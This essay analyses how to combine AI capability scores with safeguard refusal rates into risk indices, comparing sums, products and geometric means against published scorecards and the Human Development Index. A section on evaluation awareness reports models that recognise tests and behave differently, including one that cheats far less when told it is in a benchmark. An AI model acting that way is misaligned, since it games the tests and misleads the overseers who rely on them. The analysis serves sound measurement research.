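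In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three ratings with an action priority table. Engineers look up the three ratings together in the table. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, this is meant to ensure that a high severity "cannot be multiplied away". The table depends only on the order of the ratings, so renumbering them in the same order has no effect. Whoever writes the table still has to decide, for each combination, whether good detection makes up for a severe outcome. An AI score that codes "low" to "critical" capability as 1 to 4 and multiplies by a safeguard grade has all the problems of multiplying the three ratings.

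### What capability results supply

Most capability scores start as the percentage of questions or tasks a model gets right. This percentage has a true zero as a measure of test performance, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it does little more than rank models by the underlying capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but that doesn't make them 50% better. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, after which leading models get nearly the same c even if their abilities differ.

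Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around saturation by linking many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 160 to 170 would add only about 4 percentage points on ARC-AGI. Someone who uses raw percentages for c could therefore record the same ten-point gain in ECI as 0.20, 0.47 or 0.04.

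The index is at best an interval scale. Epoch AI sets its zero and unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version placed GPT-5 at 2.7. Suppose models at 150 and 130 have safeguard failure rates of 10% and 12%. Multiplying each model's index score by its failure rate gives 15.0 and 15.6, so the weaker model looks riskier. If Epoch AI had placed the two anchors at 50 and 30, the products would be 5.0 and 3.6, and the stronger model would look riskier.

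A builder who wants to multiply can convert the index to odds of success, which, unlike the index, have a true zero. In the formula above, the odds of a correct answer are e^(α(C − D)), so moving the index's zero multiplies every model's odds by the same factor without changing the ranking. But the odds depend heavily on the slope, α. A gain of ten ECI points multiplies them by 2.2 at WeirdML's slope and by 8.2 at ARC-AGI's. The builder should choose the slope using evidence of how performance on the harmful task changes with capability, which a general index can't provide.

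Even the intervals between scores depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that other curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The broad picture seems robust, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. But the spacing could decide the result when a sum or product is used to compare closely matched models.

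### What refusal rates supply

A refusal rate, s, is easier to interpret because it is based on a count of refusals. The safeguard failure rate, 1 − s, has a true zero, and its ratios are more informative than those of s. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts failures by 90%, although s itself rises by only 10%.

However, the unit depends on the choice of requests. If testers double a test set by adding requests that every model refuses, every failure rate halves. For X and Y above, the failure rates drop from 0.8 and 0.58 to 0.4 and 0.29, and the mean risks change from 0.65 and 0.64 to 0.45 and 0.495, so Y replaces X as the riskier model. The products also halve, but their order doesn't change, and Y's remains slightly higher. This is a practical advantage of multiplying, provided every model really does refuse the added requests.

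### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A rescaled s is useless if its benchmark measures something other than safeguards. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues derived a general capability score from models' results on standard benchmarks and checked how strongly results on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could report progress on such a safety benchmark just by training a more capable model.

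The problem seems to depend on the kind of test, because the UK AI Security Institute later found only a weak relation between capability and resistance to real attacks. Attack results are therefore a better source for s than safety-themed tests of knowledge or reasoning.

When a safety benchmark partly measures capability, the combined score understates how much risk rises with capability. If the benchmark measures only capability, s equals c, and the mean of c and 1 − s is 0.5 for every model, however dangerous. The product becomes c(1 − c), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the more capable model appears safer. A partial overlap distorts the score less but can still hide most of the difference in risk. If two models have c at 0.5 and 0.9, and their safeguards really work half the time, their true products are 0.25 and 0.45. If the measured s is an equal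 mix of real safeguard strength and capability, s is 0.5 and 0.7, and the products are 0.25 and 0.27.

Overlapping measurements can also make a knowledgeable model lose points twice for what it knows. The EuroSafeAI index reverses scores on the weapons test WMDP, so a higher score counts against the model, and it can also mark the model down for general capability.

Two measurements can be highly correlated without double counting. The OECD handbook discusses an index of business computing in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and it advises considering what each indicator measures as well as the statistics. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, and removing that part of s would discard real protection. Running the same benchmark with the model's safeguards disabled would help to distinguish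 real protection from double counting, because a score that hardly changes would mean the benchmark was measuring something other than the safeguards.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers measure s in an evaluation, but the score is supposed to describe real use, and models increasingly detect the difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. If awareness changes behaviour, a rise in s from one generation to the next may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

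Awareness of being evaluated does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so their measured s was too low. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

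peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite error in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

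The size of such an error depends on how often the model classifies a task as a likely test in each setting. Suppose a model fails on 7% of the tasks it classifies this way and 34% of the others. If it classifies 90% of evaluation runs but only 10% of real tasks as likely tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 9.7%, while the rate in real use is 31.3%. A risk score that multiplies by the measured rate would understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

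Developers seldom publish the numbers this calculation needs. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported signs of awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without separate failure rates for runs where the model suspected a test and runs where it didn't, a builder can't correct s and has to treat it as uncertain in both directions. The uncertainty is greatest where s depends on the model's conduct, as in refusals and loss of control. A separate filter that blocks dangerous outputs works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

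## Additive scores

The simplest way to combine a capability score with a safeguard failure rate is to take their weighted mean:

risk score = w × c + (1 − w) × (1 − s)

The weight on capability, w, lies between 0 and 1, and the weight on safeguards is 1 − w. At w = 0.5, raising capability by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the risk score, and raising the safeguard score by 0.1 subtracts 0.05. These effects don't depend on how capable or well protected the model already is, so raising capability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. For any weight, one extra point of safeguards offsets (1 − w)/w points of capability, which is one point at w = 0.5 and a third of a point at w = 0.75.

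This constant rate is the reason models A, B and C tie. From C (0.1, 0.1) to B (0.5, 0.5) to A (0.9, 0.9), capability and safeguards both rise by 0.4 at each step. At a rate of one for one the two changes cancel, so all three models score 0.5. Other weights break the tie:

| Weight on capability | A (0.9, 0.9) | B (0.5, 0.5) | C (0.1, 0.1) | D (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
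| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

B scores 0.5 at every weight, and either one of A and C scores higher and the other lower, or all three tie. A builder who believes B is the riskiest of the three, as the product c(1 − s) implies, can't get that result from a sum by adjusting the weights.

### Safeguards on harmless and dangerous models

Adding the two measurements makes sense only if the value of improving one does not depend on the level of the other. In misuse, better safeguards prevent more harm when the model is more capable. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful attempts a year, and both developers raise their safeguard scores from 0.5 to 0.9, which stops 400 more attempts on each model. If the first model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, the better safeguards prevent 20 successful attacks a year. If the second raises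 it by only 0.05 points, they prevent one every five years. Yet an additive risk score with equal weights falls by 0.2 for both models.

The same problem appears in real results. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on the chemical weapons knowledge test and GPT-4o scored at least 70%. The test has four choices per question, so correcting for guessing reduces these scores to about 27% and 60%. Suppose a developer cuts a model's compliance with dangerous requests from 50%, the rate for GPT-4o, to 15%. An additive score would change by the same amount however much the model knows. But if knowledge on the test carries over to the requests, the cut would prevent about 21 useful answers per 100 requests from a model with GPT-4o's knowledge and about 9 from one with Gemini's.

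A sum also gives odd results at the extremes. A chess program with no filters has c = 0 and s = 0, so at equal weights it scores 0.5, the same as the highly capable and well-protected model A. Adding perfect filters would lower its score to 0 without preventing any harm. The developer of a dangerous model could keep the score unchanged by matching a rise in capability with an equal rise in safeguards, even if the remaining failures had become much more harmful.

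These objections are weaker when all the models on a list are about equally capable. If c runs only from 0.8 to 0.9, the same change in safeguards changes the product by nearly the same amount for every model, and a suitably weighted sum can rank the models almost as the product would. Adding a much less capable model to the list makes the approximation worse.

### What the weights mean

The OECD handbook explains that weights in a sum are trade-offs, which set how much of one measurement makes up for a loss in the other. They do not measure importance, so equal weights do not mean that capability and safeguards matter equally. If every failure rate halves because testers have added requests that all models refuse, each point on the safeguard scale stands for twice as much as before. A builder who started with equal weights then has to give safeguards two thirds of the weight and capability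 one third to keep the same trade-off, although safeguards have not become more important.

A builder should therefore choose the weights by asking how much the safeguard score must rise to offset a 0.1 rise in capability. An answer of 0.3 implies w = 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.1 equals 0.25 × 0.3. It helps to ask about both a nearly harmless model and a dangerous one. If the answers differ, no single weight can fit both, and the builder needs another formula.

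The handbook covers several ways of getting weights from people. In budget allocation, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, which makes it easy to answer in terms of importance. In conjoint analysis, people judge whole alternatives, and the weights are worked out from their answers. For an AI score, experts would compare pairs of models with different values of c and s and say which is riskier, which is closer to the judgement the formula has to reproduce.

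Even a well-chosen weight is a poor guide to how much a measurement affects the final ranking. In *Ratings and Rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) studied six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They estimated how much the variation in an index would shrink if one of its components were held fixed, and found that a component's actual influence was often very different from its stated weight.

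One cause is that some measurements vary more than others. Suppose the models on a list have capability scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and safeguard failure rates between 0.05 and 0.65. At equal weights, differences in capability can move the score by at most 0.05, while differences in safeguards can move it by 0.30, so the ranking is close to one based on safeguards alone. Capability would need a weight of about 0.86 to have the same influence, but then one point of safeguards would offset only a sixth of a point of capability, which the builder may consider far too little. The same weight sets both the trade-off and the influence, so the builder usually can't choose both.

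Correlation between the measurements can also make their apparent influence differ from their weights. Models A, B and C differ greatly in capability, which has half the weight. They still get the same score, because the more capable models have stronger safeguards that offset the difference. Someone who saw only these three scores would conclude that capability had no influence.

### Four scorecards that average

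The Center for AI Safety and Artificial Analysis publish scorecards that average safety measurements of models, and the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI do the same for companies. None of the four scorecards counts model capability, so they show how to average safety measurements but not how much safety should offset a given amount of capability.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its Risk Index as the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover:

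- answering dual-use questions in biology
- resistance to jailbreaks
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- giving false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text adventure games

When the index launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the center's separate capability rankings for text and vision but came ninth on risk. A plain average gives each test a sixth of the weight, so a model can offset a 10-point worse result on jailbreaks by being 10 points less overconfident about academic questions. Few people who worry about biological weapons would accept that trade. Capability may also affect the index indirectly, because the biology test measures how useful a model's answers are, and a model that knows no virology could do well on it without refusing anything.

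Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, using a mean that gives more weight to refusals. If the score left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would run them that way. It plots the index against its measure of intelligence but does not combine the two into one score.

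Including harmless requests reduces the advantage of refusing everything but doesn't remove it. Suppose the index were an arithmetic mean with a weight of 0.7 on refusals of harmful requests and 0.3 on answers to harmless ones. A model that refused every request would score 70, the same as a model that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones. A model that answered everything would score 30. These scores may suit a customer choosing a product, but someone building a risk score should use only the refusal rate on harmful requests, because refusing more harmless requests lowers the Safety Index without making the model more dangerous.

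For its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can check only how the domain scores combine into the overall grade. One indicator is whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a company can do well on it whatever the tests find. The model results that the index does use, including the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, measure safety.

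Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, although it got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. That domain makes up a sixth of the total, and a D+ means a score below 1.7. If the experts had given Anthropic zero for it, the overall score would have dropped by less than 0.29, to about 2.4, still a C+.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, including whether the company pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. They then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they judged it to be. Where a company can reach the same goal in different ways, some criteria use the better of two results instead of an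 average. The criteria form four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Because the assessment covers only documents, a company with strong practices and a vague framework gets a low score. A company can also get a high score for commitments it doesn't keep. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

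The two ratings rank some companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind (2.01) well ahead of Meta (1.32). SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on explicit commitments, whereas other ratings also count things like safety research. Since both organisations take averages, the choice of inputs probably explains more of the disagreement than the formula does.

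### How a zero disappears

SaferAI's results for OpenAI on risk identification show what averaging can hide. The dimension has three parts, and OpenAI got zero on one of them:

| Part of risk identification | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | 40% | 63% | 25.2 |
| Looking for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 18% | 7.2 |
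| Total | 100% | | 32.4 |

The published total of 32% was the highest of the 12 companies. A reader who sees only that figure can't distinguish OpenAI's framework from one that scores 32% on all three parts. The zero is even harder to see in the overall score. Risk identification makes up a quarter of that score, so a company that ignores the search for unknown risks loses at most five points out of 100.

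Meta had a similar result in an earlier SaferAI table of five companies, which the Future of Life Institute published. It scored 13%, 0% and 69% on the same three parts, with the same weights, and its total of 33% was also the highest in the table.

The 12-company results also show that a part's weight can differ from its influence on the total. The search for unknown risks has half the weight of each of the other parts of risk identification, but companies scored only 0% to 10% on it, so it can change a company's risk identification score by at most 2 points. The classification of known risks can change that score by 21 points and risk modelling by 15. Only Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored above zero on unknown risks, and they averaged 14% for risk identification as a whole, compared with about 18% for the other nine companies.

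Whether a high score in one area should offset a zero in another depends on what the total is for. A rating meant to encourage gradual improvement can reasonably give a company credit for classifying known risks carefully, even if it never looks for new ones. Offsetting is harder to defend when the zero is for a safeguard that an attacker can test. If a model's biological safeguards stop nobody, excellent cyber safeguards do not help against someone who wants a pathogen. Similar concerns affected older indices, including the Human Development Index, which replaced its arithmetic mean in 2010.

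### Where sums work well

A sum is easier to break into parts than any other formula. SaferAI gives Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%, and the one-point difference splits exactly into the four dimensions. Anthropic scores 3.5 points higher on governance and 0.75 higher on risk treatment, but 1.5 lower on risk identification and 1.75 lower on risk analysis. A reader who thinks governance has too much weight can see that Anthropic's lead depends on it. In a product, the effect of each input depends on the others, so a difference can't be divided up as simply.

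Adding test results together also reduces the effect of random error. If six tests each have an independent random error of about 6 points, their average has an error of about 2.4 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. Averaging does not reduce errors that the tests share. If a model recognises all six as tests and behaves better on each, the average will be too favourable by as much as the individual results.

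With only two inputs, the same tolerance can be a drawback. Suppose testers measure a safeguard failure rate of 3% when the true rate is 1%. This error distorts the mean much less than the product, because it raises an equal-weight mean of c and 1 − s by only 0.01 but triples the product. But if the safeguards really have become three times as likely to fail, the added harm from misuse has tripled too, and the mean still rises by only 0.01.

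Averaging is most convincing when the inputs all measure the same thing. The Intelligence Index v5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines nine evaluations of capability, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each weighted at 25%. Coding's share is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15 points), which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10 points). If a model does badly on one coding test and well on the other, it probably codes reasonably well and the low score probably reflects an unsuitable test. Letting the good result offset the bad one therefore gives a better estimate than either result alone.

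A builder can use the same approach for one input of a risk score. For example, they can average several tests of how much a model helps with virology to get c, then combine c with the safeguard failure rate by another rule. Repeated measurements of the same attack on the safeguards belong in an average, but results for different attacks may not, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

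Expected harms from separate sources can also be added, provided they are in the same unit and no damage is counted twice. If a model adds $30 million a year in expected damage from cyberattacks and $50 million from biological misuse, it adds $80 million in total, even if the same people are behind both. The builder multiplies c by 1 − s within each source, then adds the weighted results. Each weight now has a definite meaning, the number of attempts times the damage per successful attack. Suppose c(1 − s) is 0.08 for cyberattacks and 0.02 for biological misuse, and the weight for biological misuse is ten times as large. With weights of 1 and 10, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.20, so biological misuse accounts for 71% of the total despite its lower c(1 − s).

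## Multiplicative scores

Within a single type of harm, a builder who thinks damage requires both a capable model and a safeguard failure can multiply the two:

risk score = c × (1 − s)

In a product, better safeguards lower the risk score in proportion to the model's capability, c, rather than by the same amount for every model, as in a sum. Raising the safeguard score by 0.1 lowers the risk score by 0.09 for a model with c = 0.9 and by 0.01 for one with c = 0.1. The chess program that scored 0.5 under the additive rule scores 0 under the multiplicative one, with or without filters.

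The rate of exchange follows from small changes. If capability rises by Δc, the score goes up by about (1 − s)Δc. If the safeguard score rises by Δs, the score goes down by cΔs. The two cancel when

Δc / Δs = c / (1 − s)

The rate is 9 for model A, 1 for B, 0.11 for C and 1 for D. If A's developer raises s from 0.90 to 0.91, capability can rise from 0.9 to 1.0, the top of the scale, and the score will still be 0.09. The same 0.01 increase in s for C offsets a rise in capability of only about 0.001. B and D have the same rate, although D's score is more than three times B's, because the rate depends only on the ratio between the two factors.

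Halving the failure rate offsets a doubling of capability, whatever the starting point. Taking the logarithm of the product gives log c + log(1 − s), an equally weighted sum, so a builder who multiplies has also chosen weights. Multiplying c by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so the builder has to use an exponent to give capability more influence. With c²(1 − s), doubling capability quadruples the score, which fits a case where the number of attempts grows in proportion to capability. The exponent also lowers A's rate of exchange from 9 to 4.5.

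### When safeguards are nearly perfect

If s = 1, the product is zero for any capability. A model with c = 1 and s = 0.999 scores 0.001, which is 90 times lower than the score of C, a model that can hardly do any harm. This is correct if the safeguards fail once in a thousand campaigns against the attackers who matter, but it is difficult to know that they do.

At c = 0.9, a safeguard score of 0.99 gives a risk of 0.009 and a score of 0.98 gives 0.018, so an error of 0.01 in s doubles the risk score. Near s = 0.5, the same error changes the risk score by only 2%. The best-protected models, which are often also the most capable, therefore have the least certain risk scores in relative terms.

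Testers need about 2,300 independent tries on each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. If a model's safeguards hold in all of 100 tries, the natural estimate of its safeguard score is s = 1, which makes its risk score zero. Yet a model that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 tries without a failure about 5% of the time. Someone building a cautious risk score can therefore use 3% as the failure rate for a model with a clean record. Two such models with capability scores of 0.9 and 0.3 then get risk scores of 0.027 and 0.009 instead of both scoring zero.

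Errors in the two inputs also compound. If the capability score could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the failure rate by a factor of 3, the product could be wrong by a factor of 6. If the errors are independent, a factor of about 3.7 is more typical.

A product also goes out of date quickly. If someone publishes a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards of a model with c = 0.9 and s = 0.99, the product rises a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.9, while the equal-weight mean only doubles. The jump fairly reflects the change in risk, but a very low product is reliable only while the safeguard test behind it is still good evidence.

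### Severity beyond the top of the scale

A capability score can't exceed 1, even if the damage a model can help cause keeps growing. Suppose a developer's old and new models both complete every task on a hacking test, so c = 1 for each. The old model can help with attacks that cause $10 million in damage each, and the new one with attacks that cause $1 billion each. Between the two releases, the developer cuts the safeguard failure rate from 10% to 1%.

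The product falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the new model looks ten times safer. But if people make 1,000 attempts a year on each model, and one in 100 of the attacks that get past the safeguards succeeds, expected annual losses rise tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million.

Measuring severity in losses removes the ceiling. The builder replaces c with the gain in an attacker's chance of success times the damage per success, in dollars or lives, and multiplies that by the number of attempts and the failure rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm as its basic quantity for cyber and biological misuse, and its risk models account for how a developer releases the model. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical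 terrorist attacks, and wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Including losses in the formula also shows the builder how much safeguards must improve as severity grows. To hold expected losses at $10 million when each attack costs $1 billion, the failure rate has to fall from 10% to 0.1%. To support that figure, testers would need to make about 3,000 independent attempts to break the safeguards and fail every time. If each attack cost $100 billion, the rate would have to be 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 failed attempts to support. At some level of severity, testing can no longer show that the safeguards are good enough, but a formula with c capped at 1 would still produce reassuringly small numbers.

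Loss estimates can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more, as Righetti's range for epidemic deaths was. An expected loss also treats a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster as equal to a certain loss of $10 million, and many people would not. If builders use the logarithms of losses to get a shorter scale, multiplying them by a failure rate repeats the mistake of the risk priority number. A $10 million loss becomes 7 and a $1 billion loss becomes 9, so the second counts as 1.3 times as bad as the first, when it is 100 times as bad.

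### Multiplying safety scores instead

Some builders multiply measurements for which higher values mean more safety. They usually take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking, but reversing the inputs to 1 − c and s turns the "and" rule into an "or" rule, so a system scores as risky if either its capability is high or its safeguards are weak.

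The table gives both scores for the four models, with the rate of exchange next to each.

| Model (c, s) | Product c(1 − s), high means risk | Rate of exchange | Geometric mean of 1 − c and s, high means safe | Rate of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.9) | 0.09 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| B (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (0.1, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 9 |
| D (0.9, 0.1) | 0.81 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

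For the geometric mean, the rate is (1 − c)/s, which swaps the rates that the product gives A and C. For the highly capable model A, one extra point of safeguards offsets nine points of capability under the product but a ninth of a point under the geometric mean. Two builders could therefore both call their scores multiplicative and disagree about where better safeguards help most.

### The Human Development Index

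The best-documented argument over a geometric mean concerns countries. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, writes out the old and new formulas. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three values:

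old HDI = (life + schooling + income) / 3

Since then it has been their geometric mean:

new HDI = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3)

*An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) explains that the index replaced the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions with the geometric mean to make them less substitutable. Under the arithmetic mean, a country could make up for a low value on one dimension at a constant rate, however low it was. A country with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.40 under the arithmetic mean but 0.36 under the geometric mean. A country with 0.4 on all three scores 0.40 under both.

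Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected to the rates at which the new formula traded one component of the index against another. He argued that it had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise this. The formula also now put a value on extra schooling that was many times the economic return.

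The complaint about longevity arises because, under the geometric mean, one point of life expectancy is worth the income score divided by the life expectancy score, in points of income. If a poor country scores 0.6 for life expectancy and 0.2 for income, a third of a point of income makes up for a lost point of life expectancy. Under the old formula, it took a full point. Because income is the lowest of the three scores, the formula puts a high value on raising it and a low value on raising the other two. The index also uses the logarithm of income, so a point of income is a much smaller sum of money in a poor country than in a rich one. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* notes that critics already found the index's value for longevity in poor countries low before the change lowered it further. The Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed these trade-offs.

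A second dispute was about who loses from the new formula. *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI), argued that the index's results did not fit the charge that its design was biased against Africa. The rejoinder, DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), kept the 2010 data fixed and changed only the formula. Countries with a low HDI scored considerably lower under the new formula, and a disproportionate number of them are in sub-Saharan Africa. A geometric mean tends to have this effect because the same gaps between values lower it more when the values are low. The geometric mean of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 is about 2% below their arithmetic mean, but for 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 it is about 9% below.

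Ravallion's remedy was to adopt one of a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The paper traces the HDI's odd trade-offs and the Chakravarty indices' odd rankings to assumptions behind each method and shows how to build an index without them.

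Ravallion's criticism has held up well, and Anand calls it "compelling". Zambrano's reply does not refute it but adds a second requirement, that the ranking look right. A builder needs to check both, because acceptable rates of exchange can still produce a poor ranking, and a ranking can look right even when the formula puts almost no value on something important.

A highly capable model has a low value for 1 − c, so better safeguards raise the geometric mean of its safety scores only slightly, just as longer lives raise the HDI only slightly in countries where income is low. This small effect is strange for misuse, because safeguards prevent the most harm on the most capable models.

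### EuroSafeAI's capability slider

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, is a geometric mean of this kind. Its 1,188 test items come from public benchmarks and cover four categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues gave the models each item in reworded forms and inside a simulated deployment, such as a workplace. They exclude results for the original wording from the score because the published questions may have been in a model's training data.

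The resulting safety score, s, and the capability score, c, both run from 0 to 100. The visitor's slider sets the weight on capability, w:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 the score is s, which Emmerson and colleagues describe as the model's propensity for harm. At w = 1 the score is 100 − c, and the model's behaviour no longer affects it. The table shows the four invented models and a fifth, E, which is as capable as A and has perfect safeguards.

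| Weight on capability | A (90, 90) | B (50, 50) | C (10, 10) | D (90, 10) | E (90, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 50 | 17 | 10 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 50 | 52 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The difference from the plain product is clearest for E, whose product c(1 − s) is zero because no attempt gets past its safeguards. At w = 0.5, E scores 31.6 on the index, a D on the dashboard's grading scale, and ranks well below B, whose safeguards fail half the time. Improving safeguards could not raise E's grade, because s is already at its maximum.

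No slider setting recovers the ranking by expected harm. The product c(1 − s) ranks both A and C as safer than B. In the index, A scores above B only if w is below about 0.27, and C scores above B only if w is above about 0.73, so no single setting puts both above B.

The plain product estimates how much harm is likely to come through the model with its developer's current safeguards. The geometric mean measures how far the model is from being both limited in capability and well behaved. A reader might reasonably prefer the geometric mean if, for example, they expect any safeguard to fail eventually or object to very capable systems as such. Someone deciding which of two protected models would give attackers more help needs the plain product.

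The index and the product can rank real models differently. On the index's average results, Claude Sonnet 5 has a safety score of 87.9 and Mistral Small 4 has 44.8. Suppose, for illustration, that their capability scores are 60 and 20. At w = 0.5, the index is then 59.3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.9 for Mistral Small 4, so the Mistral model looks slightly safer. On a scale from 0 to 1, their products are 0.07 and 0.11, which makes the Mistral model about 50% riskier.

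Both calculations are only as good as their inputs, and the index's c is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general capability. If a developer makes a model better at office work and coding without making it more useful to someone who wants a pathogen, the model's score still falls in every category unless the slider is at zero. The weapons test WMDP would be closer to a harm-specific c. The dashboard shows it as a diagnostic but excludes it from the grades because Emmerson and colleagues judge that it does not reflect the risk they want to measure.

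The safety score also measures only part of how well safeguards resist an attacker. The rewording changes the tone or framing of a request, but nobody searches for the wording most likely to get past a particular model's safeguards. GPT-oss-120b averages 83.5, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.7, although OpenAI published GPT-oss-120b's weights and anyone can train away its refusals. For a model with c = 0.5, lowering s from 0.835 to zero would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.5.

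Averaging before multiplying loses information too. In the published figures, each company's overall score is the mean of its four category scores, and the formula combines that mean with a single capability score. For example, a model might have c = 0.9 in biology and 0.1 in hacking, with safeguards of 0.9 in one field and 0.1 in the other. If the strong safeguards are in biology, the two products are 0.09 and 0.09, for a total of 0.18. If they are in hacking, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Capability and safeguards both average 0.5 in either case, so a score built from these averages is the same whether or not the strong safeguards are in the more dangerous field.

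### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI's summary of its 2025 results gives no formula for the Risk Index and refers readers to the full report. The meaning of the rises in that summary depends heavily on the formula.

The next table shows how much the product c(1 − s), and with it the expected harm from misuse, would have risen under three possible formulas. The last column is for the case where c and 1 − s both started at 0.5 and only capability changed.

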